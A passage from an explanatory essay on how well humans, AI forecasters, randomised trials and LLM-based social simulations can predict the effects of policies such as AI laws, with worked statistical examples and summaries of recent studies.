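Another objection is that forecasters see the market's price before they answer the market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) therefore compares every entry with a forecaster who just repeats the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than this forecaster. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would be significantly better if tested alone. Those separate tests are reasonable to consider because other people had singled out both entries before Dominus ran the analysis.

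Dominus also shows how much seeing the market price improves forecasts. On an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so most AI systems on the leaderboard were making a good forecast slightly worse. The superforecasters saw the price too, so this result is no evidence that they forecast independently while the AI systems did not. About half of the market questions also had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for anyone to stand out.

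FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids most of these problems. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same period, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. It is roughly 100 times the average logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1 means about 1% less.

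| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Wilson (2026) reported the last of these on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. The spring comparison covered only 99 questions, so the teams may not be exactly equal, but the bots had clearly improved a lot in a year.

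Pooling more bots made the forecasts worse. The combined forecasts of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while those of all 274 scored −12.08. Averaging can't cancel errors that most of the bots share.

### Whether there is room left

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because human forecasts are already close to the irreducible error. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes them and calls the prediction a great test case. The prediction is a rare example of a claim about irreducible uncertainty that could soon turn out to be wrong.

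Daniel Reeves supports a similar view with a study he co-wrote in 2010, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football and 6% on film takings. Alexander replies, in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, that sports leagues deliberately make matches hard to predict, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. In the football data, the gap in Brier score between a naive guess and the market was 0.04. On Metaculus's mostly political questions, the gap between a naive guess and the professionals is 0.13, so people have already removed about three times as much uncertainty there as they could in football. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people. By his rough estimates, the gain would be modest. When a market gives 50% to something that will happen, the best possible AI might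 give it between 54% and 62% on average.

Liptay and colleagues provide firmer evidence that forecasting still had some room for improvement in early 2026. They collected 1,417 questions from October 2025 whose answers were known by the end of that year, about a quarter of them on regulation and policy. They also saved millions of web pages from before the answers were known, so that AI agents could research each question as if it were still October. The best single agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.130. Averaging four agents improved the score to 0.125. A system they built that also corrected for past overconfidence and used forecasts on related questions scored 0.119.

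All of these systems searched the same saved pages, so at least 0.011 of the best agent's error came from ignorance. The paper's figures imply that a forecaster who gave every question the same base rate would have scored about 0.20, so the improved system accounted for about 40% of the variation in outcomes. At most the remaining 60% is irreducible for anyone with those pages, and the true share could be much lower.

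The remaining error is harder to explain. Liptay and colleagues ran the Claude agent eight times on each of 200 especially difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The agent may have made a consistent mistake, or the saved pages may have lacked the necessary facts. It could also be bad luck, since an event correctly given a 20% chance still happens one time in five. The researchers say they cannot separate these explanations.

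Expert forecasters read the agent's reasoning on 130 of its worst questions and found a significant error of judgement in only 24. Many of these errors were about whether political and business leaders would do what they had said, what those leaders really wanted, and how institutions work. For example, when Nigeria's university lecturers began a two-week warning strike, their union's president said the next phase would be total. The agent put the chance of a further strike of at least a week at 72%. The improved system took into account that talks had made progress on five of seven demands and that the union usually gave the government time after a warning strike, and it put the chance at 30%. The union suspended the strike and later signed a deal.

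Forecasting the course of an AI bill requires this kind of judgement. These errors reflect ignorance, since another system avoided some of them using the same documents, and the models available at the end of 2026 may make fewer. In the other 106 cases, the experts found no serious flaw in the reasoning, but the forecast was still far off.

If AI forecasters stop improving at about the human level, that won't prove Kapoor and Narayanan right. AI systems learn from human writing and use the same news as human forecasters, so they could share the same blind spots. A clear AI lead over the best human forecasters would be easier to interpret, because it would mean those forecasters had been missing something they could have known.

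### Questions that never get an answer

AI progress is still an odd exception to forecasters' general success. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The effects of an AI law years from now depend partly on how capable AI is by then, so forecasts of those effects have the same weakness.

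Tournament questions also have to be precise, and a precise question can exclude events that matter. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in June 2026 the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. Someone also has to think of the right question, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that no benchmark tests this.

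More importantly, nearly all of these are state forecasts. People became superforecasters, and AI systems caught up with them, by making thousands of forecasts and finding out which were wrong. Forecasts of a law's effect give much less such feedback, since nobody sees what would have happened without the law. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make a related argument in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that tournaments are badly suited to forecasting catastrophes because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

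The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts in around late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts. Alexander reports that the institute is now also studying causal forecasts, using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. This lets them score a forecast of the decision's effect against its actual effect.

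## Forecasts of what an intervention will do

In a randomised trial, researchers pick people at random to receive a treatment, such as a cash grant, and compare them with a control group that goes without. If the groups are large, they differ on average only in the treatment, so the difference between their later outcomes estimates the treatment's average effect. Anyone can then score a forecast of the effect against that estimate.

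Sampling error in a trial's estimate makes forecasts look less accurate, on average, than they are. Economists often express effects in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. Suppose a training programme truly raises earnings by 0.15 SD, a forecaster predicted 0.10 SD, and the trial has a standard error of 0.05 SD. The expected squared gap between forecast and result is 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.005. Even someone who predicted the true effect would have an expected squared gap of half that. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, therefore also reports scores after subtracting the squared standard error.

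### One expert or thirty

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, gave nearly 10,000 online workers the same simple task and tried 18 ways of motivating them, including different rates of pay and comparisons with other workers. They told 208 academic experts the results for three rates of pay and asked them to predict how much effort workers would make under the other 15.

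The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. If suitably rescaled, it would account for about 59% (0.77 squared) of the variation between treatments. The average forecast missed by 5% of the mean score, while individual forecasts missed by 8%, and the average was more accurate than 96% of individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of just five experts improved accuracy a lot.

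Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out:

squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their forecasts.

Suppose a campaign raises the vaccination rate by 4 percentage points, and three experts predict increases of 1, 4 and 10. Their squared errors are 9, 0 and 36, which average 15. The average forecast is 5, and its squared error is 1, which equals the average squared error of 15 minus the forecasts' variance of 14. One expert was right, but nobody could have known beforehand which one. If all three had predicted 10, their average would have been no more accurate than each individual forecast.

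Officials often need to know only which of two policies will have the larger effect. *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Otis) tested whether experts can predict this, using forecasts by 863 academic experts of the results of seven large trials in Kenya, Jordan, Sweden and the United States. Across 161 pairs of policies, individual experts picked the better one 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging the forecasts of 30 experts raised this to 86%, or 92% for pairs whose measured effects clearly differed. Averaging just ten gave most of the improvement.

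In the Swedish trial, paying people about $24 to get a COVID-19 vaccine raised vaccination by just over 4 percentage points, while giving them information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7 points. Only 55% of the experts predicted that the money would do more, but when Otis averaged the predicted effects across groups of 30 experts, the groups got this right nearly every time. A majority vote among 30 people who are each right 55% of the time would be right only about 70% of the time. Averaging did better because it gives more weight to experts who expect a big difference.

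The 86% is less certain than 161 comparisons might suggest. Otis formed the crowds by drawing repeatedly from the experts on each trial, so a crowd of 30 largely reproduces the average view of its group, and there were only seven groups. Many of the comparisons also share a policy. Individual experts' accuracy varied a lot between trials. They did quite well at comparing psychotherapy with cash in rural Kenya, but were right only about half the time about ways of encouraging Americans to wear masks.

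### Expertise and confidence

Asking several experts is better than relying on the most eminent one. DellaVigna and Pope found that professors with more citations were, if anything, less accurate, and that experts who had written about a treatment were no better at predicting its result. The experts had expected their most cited colleagues to do better.

Students and online workers were worse than the experts at predicting how much effort people would make, but they ranked the treatments just as well. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the experts. Many online workers misjudged the general level of effort (the state forecast), which made all their forecasts too high or too low without changing the order of the treatments.

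The public does much worse on some subjects. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate than the economists about both the average outcomes and the effects. Giving households well-chosen reference numbers, or paying them to make more effort, improved their forecasts about as much as having a university education did. Part of the gap was therefore easy to remove, and may have arisen because households didn't know what size of result is normal in such experiments.

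Different kinds of experts may also be useful for different decisions. Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics are more specific, and practitioners more sensitive, in forecasting interventions*, collected predictions from 1,181 people about a trial with 32,059 participants. The trial tested 75 possible effects of interventions meant to reduce American partisans' hostility towards each other and their support for political violence or undemocratic practices. Academics and practitioners (people who work directly on the problem) both predicted the results better than the public. Academics recognised more of the interventions that failed, and practitioners more of those that worked. Optimism could explain part of this, since people who expect every intervention to work will identify all the successes. But practitioners were also better at predicting which interventions would do best,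 which is harder to explain by optimism.

The largest collection of such forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post planned studies and others predict the results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 had results. The average forecast was quite informative about the actual effect. Academics were more accurate than other people, but specialists in a field were no more accurate than other academics.

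In Vivalt (2025), people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Vivalt attributes this to individuals who are consistently overconfident, and notes that most other research finds something different. DellaVigna and Pope, for instance, found that more confident students and online workers were more accurate. An official choosing between advisers would do better to look at their past forecasts than at their confidence. Researchers in both studies could identify superforecasters, and in DellaVigna and Pope's study, accuracy on a single test question was already quite informative about who would do well on the rest.

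### Too much optimism

Forecasters on the platform overestimated effects on average, and evidence against a programme does not always correct this. Politicians in a Pakistani province sent recorded phone messages to their constituents, some of which included questions that people could answer by pressing a key. Neither a pilot nor the full trial found any effect on what people thought of the politicians or the government. When researchers asked 280 academics and policy analysts to forecast the results of the full trial, the average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects. The forecasters stayed too optimistic even after learning that the pilot had found no effect. Only those who claimed no expertise in the subject lowered their forecasts as expected.

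Some optimism was reasonable, because the pilot was small (one politician and 1,200 households) and the forecasters may have assumed that nobody would expand a failed programme without fixing it first. Neither reason explains why the self-described experts learned less from the pilot than everyone else.

If forecasters are consistently too optimistic, others can correct for it. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend moving forecasts towards a realistic benchmark and giving more weight to people with a good record. The usual formula for the first step, after subtracting any constant bias, is

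adjusted forecast = benchmark + w × (forecast − benchmark),

where w is the variance of true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of forecast errors. Suppose similar programmes have an average effect of 0.1 SD, and their true effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. If forecast errors also have a standard deviation of 0.1, w is one half, and a forecast of 0.3 becomes 0.2. If the errors are twice as large, w is one fifth, and the same forecast becomes 0.14.

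The benchmark has to come from past studies, and these are only a rough guide to the next one. Vivalt took 47 combinations of a programme and an outcome, such as cash grants and school enrolment, and predicted each study's result from the others on the same combination. The median error was 0.093 SD, but the mean was 0.17, because some predictions were far off. (Language models had smaller errors on a newer and somewhat different set of trials.)

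### Predicting the sign

Most trials are a weak test of whether forecasters can distinguish helpful programmes from harmful ones, because researchers seldom test a programme they expect to do harm. Vivalt found relatively few harmful effects in the recent trials she collected, so a forecaster who always predicted a benefit would have been right most of the time.

When the direction of an effect is in doubt, experts can get it wrong. In one experiment, researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers to see how many would be returned. Economists predicted a return rate of 69% for wallets with no money or $13, and 66% for wallets with $94. The actual rates were 39% with no money, 57% with $13 and 66% with $94. People returned wallets more often when they held more money, while the economists had expected the amount to make no difference or to lower the rate slightly.

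*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic test. In a public goods game, each player decides how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by a fixed factor and everyone gets an equal share, so the group earns most if all contribute, but each player earns more by keeping the coins. Alsobay and colleagues tested what happens when players can also pay to fine one another. They recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of the game, such as its length and whether players could chat.

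Punishment had the direct effect that earlier research would suggest, raising contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But fines cost both the punisher and the punished player money, and groups on average ended up poorer. The effect on their earnings, measured on a scale from no cooperation to full cooperation, ranged from a fall of 44% to a rise of 43%, depending on the rules. Chance exaggerates these extremes. Repeating 20 new pairs of games 8 to 12 times each gave a range of −44% to +29%, and only about 37% of the variation in estimated effects reflected real differences between the games.

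Fifty-three academics and 500 members of the public tried to predict those 20 results, knowing the rules of each game and how well groups had done without punishment. The academics' average forecast had an R² of 0.02 and the public's 0.05, so both were about as accurate as guessing the average result of earlier games with punishment. A fairly simple statistical model fitted to 160 earlier pairs of games reached 0.53 and was more accurate than every one of the 553 people. Because there were only 20 games, the size of its lead over the academics' average is uncertain.

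The academics went wrong mostly because they did not know how the game's rules combine. Chat mattered more than any other feature, and longer games made punishment more useful only if players could talk. How much a fine cost the player who imposed it and how much it took from the player fined hardly mattered, though researchers had studied both a great deal. Averaging the academics' forecasts could not correct the error, because knowing that each feature matters had not taught them what the features do together. Otis reports a similar weakness in later work by DellaVigna and Pope, where experts predicted how stable a result would be when researchers changed the task or the participants' culture or location. Those predictions correlated only weakly with what happened.

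The punishment games are good evidence for the view that we lack models. Experts could not tell when a rule would help, but an ordinary statistical method found much of the pattern. However, the method needed data from 160 experiments, all with the same basic game.

### Five to ten years ahead

Few studies test forecasts of long-run effects, partly because few trials measure those effects. Bouguen, Huang and colleagues, in *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics*, found that relatively few trials in poor countries had long-run follow-ups.

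Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* describes how the economist David Rhys Bernard found a way to avoid most of the wait for long-run results. He chose seven trials whose 5-to-10-year results were about to arrive, and showed forecasters only the early results, typically from about two years in. Predicting a ten-year result was then like making an eight-year forecast, but Bernard could score it within months.

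Experienced forecasters did better than academics when scored on the whole range of probabilities they gave, but were no better at naming the most likely effect. Both groups did better than the public, and all three were overconfident. Bernard reported this in a chapter of his 2023 doctoral thesis, then left academia without deciding whether to publish it in a journal. People's accuracy at forecasting effects over such periods remains largely unmeasured.

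Bernard has also studied statistical predictions, which use a programme's early results to estimate its later ones. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* reports that, for trials in development economics, the error grew fairly gradually over horizons of 1 to 20 years, which is encouraging for programmes already under way. But these predictions, like those of Bernard's human forecasters, relied on early results, which a legislator deciding whether to pass an AI law does not have.

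Long-run results can surprise the people running a study. Chris Blattman of the University of Chicago ran a ten-year follow-up of a successful anti-violence programme. He says on the Social Science Prediction Platform that both the experts' predictions and the programme's results differed from what his team had expected.

### From trials to AI laws

Some of these lessons are easy to apply to AI governance. A ministry can ask ten people for separate forecasts and average them, instead of relying on the most senior or most confident adviser. It can ask which of two drafts will have a larger effect, since people seem better at comparing effects than at estimating their size. It can also run trials of small measures. If 400 companies have to report AI incidents, officials could give half of them a shorter form and see which half reports more.

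Large measures differ from most trials, which treat separate individuals. A cash grant to one Kenyan family has little effect on a family in another district, so researchers can compare the two and average over hundreds more families. Most AI policy, by contrast, acts on a few large companies and governments, which respond to the policy and to each other.

Suppose six companies build the most advanced AI systems, and a regulator picks three at random for compulsory safety tests. The tests delay those three by two months, and the other three take advantage of the delay by releasing their own systems a month early. The trial would measure a difference of three months between the groups. If the law covered all six, there would be no untested companies to take advantage of the delay, which might then be only two months. With only six companies, chance differences between them would also obscure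 an effect of either size.

The punishment games are closer to this situation, because their 2 to 20 players watched and responded to one another. Forecasts of these games that relied on judgement alone were hardly better than guessing the average. Companies may be easier to predict than strangers playing for small sums, because they have public strategies and long histories. But companies can also lobby to change the rules, which the players could not.

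The correction for optimism is also hard to transfer to AI laws. Suppose advocates of the licensing law predict that it will prevent ten incidents a year, and suppose its harms are as bad as three incidents a year. If the benchmark is zero and the advocates' forecast gets a weight of one half, the adjusted forecast is five incidents and the law is worth passing, but a weight of one fifth lowers the forecast to two, and the law does more harm than good. Economists can estimate the weight for job training or cash grants from dozens of past trials. To estimate it for AI laws, they would need to compare past forecasts with measured effects, and hardly any effects of these laws have been measurable so far.

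## Simulating societies

A simulated society, a computer model in which many artificial agents interact, might supply some of the missing evidence about AI laws. A government could run the model thousands of times each with and without the licensing law, and compare the outcomes.

### What a simulation has to get right

The agents have to behave like the people and organisations they represent. If a real company would shrink its training runs to avoid needing a licence, the simulated company must too. The agents also have to influence each other as their real counterparts do. Companies watch their competitors, officials talk to companies, and governments copy some countries more readily than others.

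The starting conditions include how many advanced chips each company owns, how much money it has left and which party controls the legislature. Some of these facts are secret. Some events come from outside the model, such as an earthquake that stops a chip factory, and the simulation should produce them about as often as they really happen. Discoveries are the hardest to include, for the reason Popper gave, although a modeller can at least try different assumptions about how fast training gets cheaper.

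Even a simulation that got all of this right could only give a distribution of outcomes under each policy. Nobody knows the starting conditions exactly, and outside shocks are partly random, so every run produces a different history. For example, a catastrophe might occur in 10% of runs without the law and 8% of runs with it. That comparison is an effect forecast, and it would be very useful to a legislator.

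### How many runs it takes

With 100 runs of each policy, the standard error of the difference between 10% and 8% is four percentage points, twice the size of the effect. Researchers usually want a test that finds a non-existent difference only 5% of the time and detects a real one 80% of the time. For that, the number of independent runs per policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

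where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of the bad outcome under the two policies, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that match the 5% and the 80%. With 10% and 8%, this gives 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 runs per policy. Rarer outcomes cost more. If the law lowers the chance from 1% to 0.8%, it still removes a fifth of the danger, but detecting this takes about 35,000 runs per policy.

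Simulations quickly become expensive when a language model makes each agent's decisions. If 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions per run, 6,400 runs require 640 million decisions.

Modellers need fewer runs if they pair them, using the same random events with and without the law. In the best case, the law never causes a catastrophe. About 400 pairs are then enough, because the outcome will differ in around eight, and in all of those the catastrophe will happen only without the law. But pairing stops helping once the law has made the two histories diverge.

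More runs reduce only the error due to chance. Suppose the model leaves out companies that move abroad, and their departure actually adds three percentage points to the risk under the law. The true risk with the law is then 11%, so the law does harm, but a million runs would still converge on 8%.

### From written rules to language models

Modellers used to write every agent's rules by hand. In 1971, for example, the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of people on a grid and moved anyone who had too few neighbours of their own kind. Segregated neighbourhoods formed even when everyone would have been content in a mixed neighbourhood.

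In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of riots that shows how much a simulation's result can depend on a small error about its agents. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot whatever the others do, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the second person waits for two rioters instead of one, the first person riots alone, even though the crowd's average willingness to riot has hardly changed.

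Models like these can show that a simple mechanism is enough to produce a pattern. Forecasting a real society with them is much more ambitious. In 2011, a group that included the physicist Dirk Helbing proposed spending about a billion euros over ten years on FuturICT, a European project to build a "Living Earth Simulator" of the world's social and economic systems. The European Commission funded projects on graphene and the brain instead, so we don't know whether the simulator would have worked.

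Language models then let researchers build agents without writing rules for them. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this history from Generative Agents, a 2023 experiment that placed 25 characters in a simulated village, where they spread news, formed relationships and organised activities together without a script. Later projects built agents from interviews with 1,000 people, and one platform grew to a million agents.

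SocioVerse2, Zhang and colleagues' own system, describes a society with two equations:

B = f(P, E) and Eₜ₊₁ = g(Eₜ, Bₜ).

In a simulated society, the behaviour B depends on the population P and its environment E, and that behaviour changes the environment at the next step. A researcher can pause the simulation at any step, split it into two branches and change something in the environment of one. This is useful for policy analysis because the simulated country can be identical in both branches until a law passes in one of them.

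One of the system's seven case studies uses Chicago census data to model residential segregation, Schelling's subject, and another models drug procurement. Others estimate economic indices, such as consumer confidence, for dates after the language model's training data ends, so that the model can't have memorized the answer. This is a sensible precaution, but a published index can confirm only a forecast of its value, not a prediction of how a tax cut would change it.

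### Predicting people who never meet

The strongest evidence that language models can predict effects comes from survey experiments, in which people read something and then answer questions alone. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 such experiments, which measured 469 effects and had 119,330 participants in representative samples of Americans. They gave the model a description of an imaginary respondent, the text from the experiment and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They then subtracted the average simulated answer in one condition from the average in another, as they would with real people.

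An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), covered 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured effects. After suitable rescaling, the predictions would account for about 72% of the variation in measured effects. In the *Nature* paper, the model was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling results.

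Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology reports that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. Forecasters who know the predictions are twice too large can halve them. Bickley also reports that combining the model's forecasts with people's forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so the model and the people must have made partly different errors.

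These results suggest that a good simulation may not need a good theory first. GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled human forecasts without being given a theory of how Americans change their minds. Bickley warns, however, that such forecasts may come from pattern-matching rather than an understanding of the mechanism. The distinction matters most for policies unlike anything in the training data, which include many AI laws.

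GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results of a second collection of 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions at once. Across their 606 effects, its accuracy was comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. Prediction may be harder when factors interact. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 psychology and management experiments with three models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interaction effects, which show whether one factor changes the influence of another. A law's effect usually depends on such interactions, as the effect of punishment did in the public goods games.

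Behaviour outside surveys is also predictable to some extent. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 economics field experiments. Their method was notably less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, topics closer to the disputes that decide whether a bill passes.

Some of the remaining error is clearly due to ignorance, because better models and training have reduced it. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested two models' forecasts of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.07 with the results, while GPT-4's correlation was 0.89, slightly higher than the 0.87 achieved by 119 human experts. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social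 Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. For studies outside its training data, its predictions were 36% better aligned with the distribution of people's answers.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but its successors are harder to test. In *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), Hewitt explains that newer models were trained on more of the published studies and can search the web for the rest. He thinks researchers may need an archive of experiments that have never been online.

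### Averages and individuals

A simulation does not have to reproduce individuals accurately to predict an average effect. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) finds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. Gupta (2026) reports in the Science News article *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins, models built to imitate particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views. Even if simulated opinions were accurate, the predicted effects might not be, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states.

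Mistakes about individuals can cancel out in a survey experiment, but not in Granovetter's square. A model that assigned all 100 people roughly the average willingness to riot would predict that nobody riots, because nobody would go first. Language models tend to make this sort of mistake, since their answers vary less than people's do. In AI policy, the first government to ban something or the first company to break an agreement may matter more than the average one.

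Jacy Anthis, who studies simulated research subjects at Stanford and the University of Chicago, is among the method's most prominent defenders. According to Miller, Anthis lists its faults as too little variety, bias, flattery, alien ways of reasoning and poor generalisation to new settings, and considers them tractable. Researchers can already reduce bias and flattery by basing agents on interviews, or by asking the model to play an expert who predicts the answers. Anthis expects alien reasoning and poor generalisation to be harder to fix, and thinks fixing them may require a general theory of how language models work. Poor generalisation matters most here because it includes trouble with new populations and large groups.

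Many researchers therefore combine simulated people with real ones. David Broska, a sociologist at Stanford, recommends a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. In its simplest form,

estimate = effect in the large simulated sample + (human effect − simulated effect, both measured in the small sample).

If 10,000 simulated people shift their opinion by 8 points, while 200 real people shift by 5 and their simulated copies shift by 9, the corrected estimate is 8 + (5 − 9) = 4 points. This correction works even when the model is badly biased, but a poor model adds little information beyond the results from the 200 real people. Estimating the effects of a national AI law this way would require a small sample of real countries instead of people.

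### When simulated people interact

Small groups of officials or executives often make decisions about AI, so group experiments are a more relevant test than surveys. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three earlier experiments on biases in foreign policy. Participants chose a response to an epidemic described in terms of lives lost or lives saved, judged whether a damaging military incident was deliberate, or evaluated a proposal from an adversary or someone else. Some decided alone, some in groups of equals, and some in groups where advisers spoke and a leader decided.

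The simulated groups, which ran on GPT-4o, responded in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons. Guessing each direction by coin toss would do at least this well 11% of the time. The human groups also showed much the same biases as people deciding alone, so a simulation could predict the groups' decisions correctly without reproducing their discussions accurately. Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude only that simulations can help researchers choose which experiments are worth running with people.

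An earlier benchmark, also cited in the study, placed GPT-4o at the restrained end of language models' foreign-policy preferences. That made GPT-4o a cautious choice for a study of hawkish bias, but the same restraint would be a problem in a simulation of a race to build advanced AI. If the simulated leaders are calmer than real ones, the race will look safer than it is.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more troubling result. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to earn as many points as possible.

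The researchers then changed how they presented this persona. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when they read it as a paragraph of plain prose, but only 23.0% of the time when they read it as a descriptive bullet list with the same meaning. Each rate is an average over 30 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the 75.2-point drop runs from 62 to 88 points, so the drop is not plausibly due to chance.

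To see what interaction between agents contributed, Ye and colleagues also had single agents play against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. In these games, the same change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27 points. The table shows the results for all four model families. The first column gives the largest shift between any two of the three formats (plain paragraph, bullet list and table), and the second gives the shift between the paragraph and the bullet list.

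| Model | Largest shift in cooperation between two agents | Extra shift compared with fixed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 points | +48.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 points | +46.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 points | +28.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 points | −8.8 points |

Interaction amplified the sensitivity in three families and reduced it in the fourth. Feedback between agents can produce either effect. As a simple model, suppose the new format makes each agent 20 points less cooperative whatever its partner does, and each agent loses another 0.6 points for every point its partner loses. Both agents then end up 20/(1 − 0.6), or 50 points, less cooperative. If the agents instead respond to a less cooperative partner by cooperating more, the feedback reduces the original change.

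Ye and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated social network of 100 agents. When they gave GPT-5.2 the personas as prose instead of bullet points, agents took the same kind of action, such as posting or replying, 99.7% of the time. But agents chose the same person to reply to or repost only 55% of the time. With prose, agents engaged more with people who disagreed with them and the network ended up less divided, though someone who read a few of their posts might not have noticed anything unusual.

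Newer models may be less sensitive to format, and DeepSeek's small shifts show that large shifts are not inevitable, but researchers still have to test each model. In the same game, changing how the instructions described the situation shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19 points, while changing how the agents' memories were presented shifted it by at most 6. Nobody could have worked out from first principles which of these choices would matter.

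### Checking a simulation against the world

Validation means checking that a simulation matches what it is supposed to represent. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that ordinary accuracy tests fail here because nobody observes the counterfactual. If a country passes the licensing law, researchers can check only the forecast that assumed it would pass.

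A distribution is even harder to check. Researchers can run a simulation the 3,200 times needed to distinguish a 10% risk from an 8% one, but they need real cases to learn which is right. By the same statistical standards, they would need about 1,700 comparable cases to tell whether events given a 10% probability in a simulation actually happen 8% of the time.

Older agent models had this problem too. A 2026 review by Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg calls validation the central challenge for simulations built on language models. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) summarise the review in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. By their account, language models may make agents more realistic, but they add uncertainties of their own. Their workings are opaque, so nobody can read the rule behind an agent's decision as a modeller can with Schelling's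 households. Language models also carry cultural biases, their output is partly random, and the training that makes them polite and harmless changes how they play other people.

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Ben Recht (2026) distinguishes measuring from forecasting. A poll of what voters think today measures something vague, and Recht doubts that simulated voters can replace such a poll. But there is nothing wrong with using a model to predict something countable, such as the votes in an election, because the count will show whether the model was right. Policy simulations need countable outcomes, and three kinds of test could provide them.

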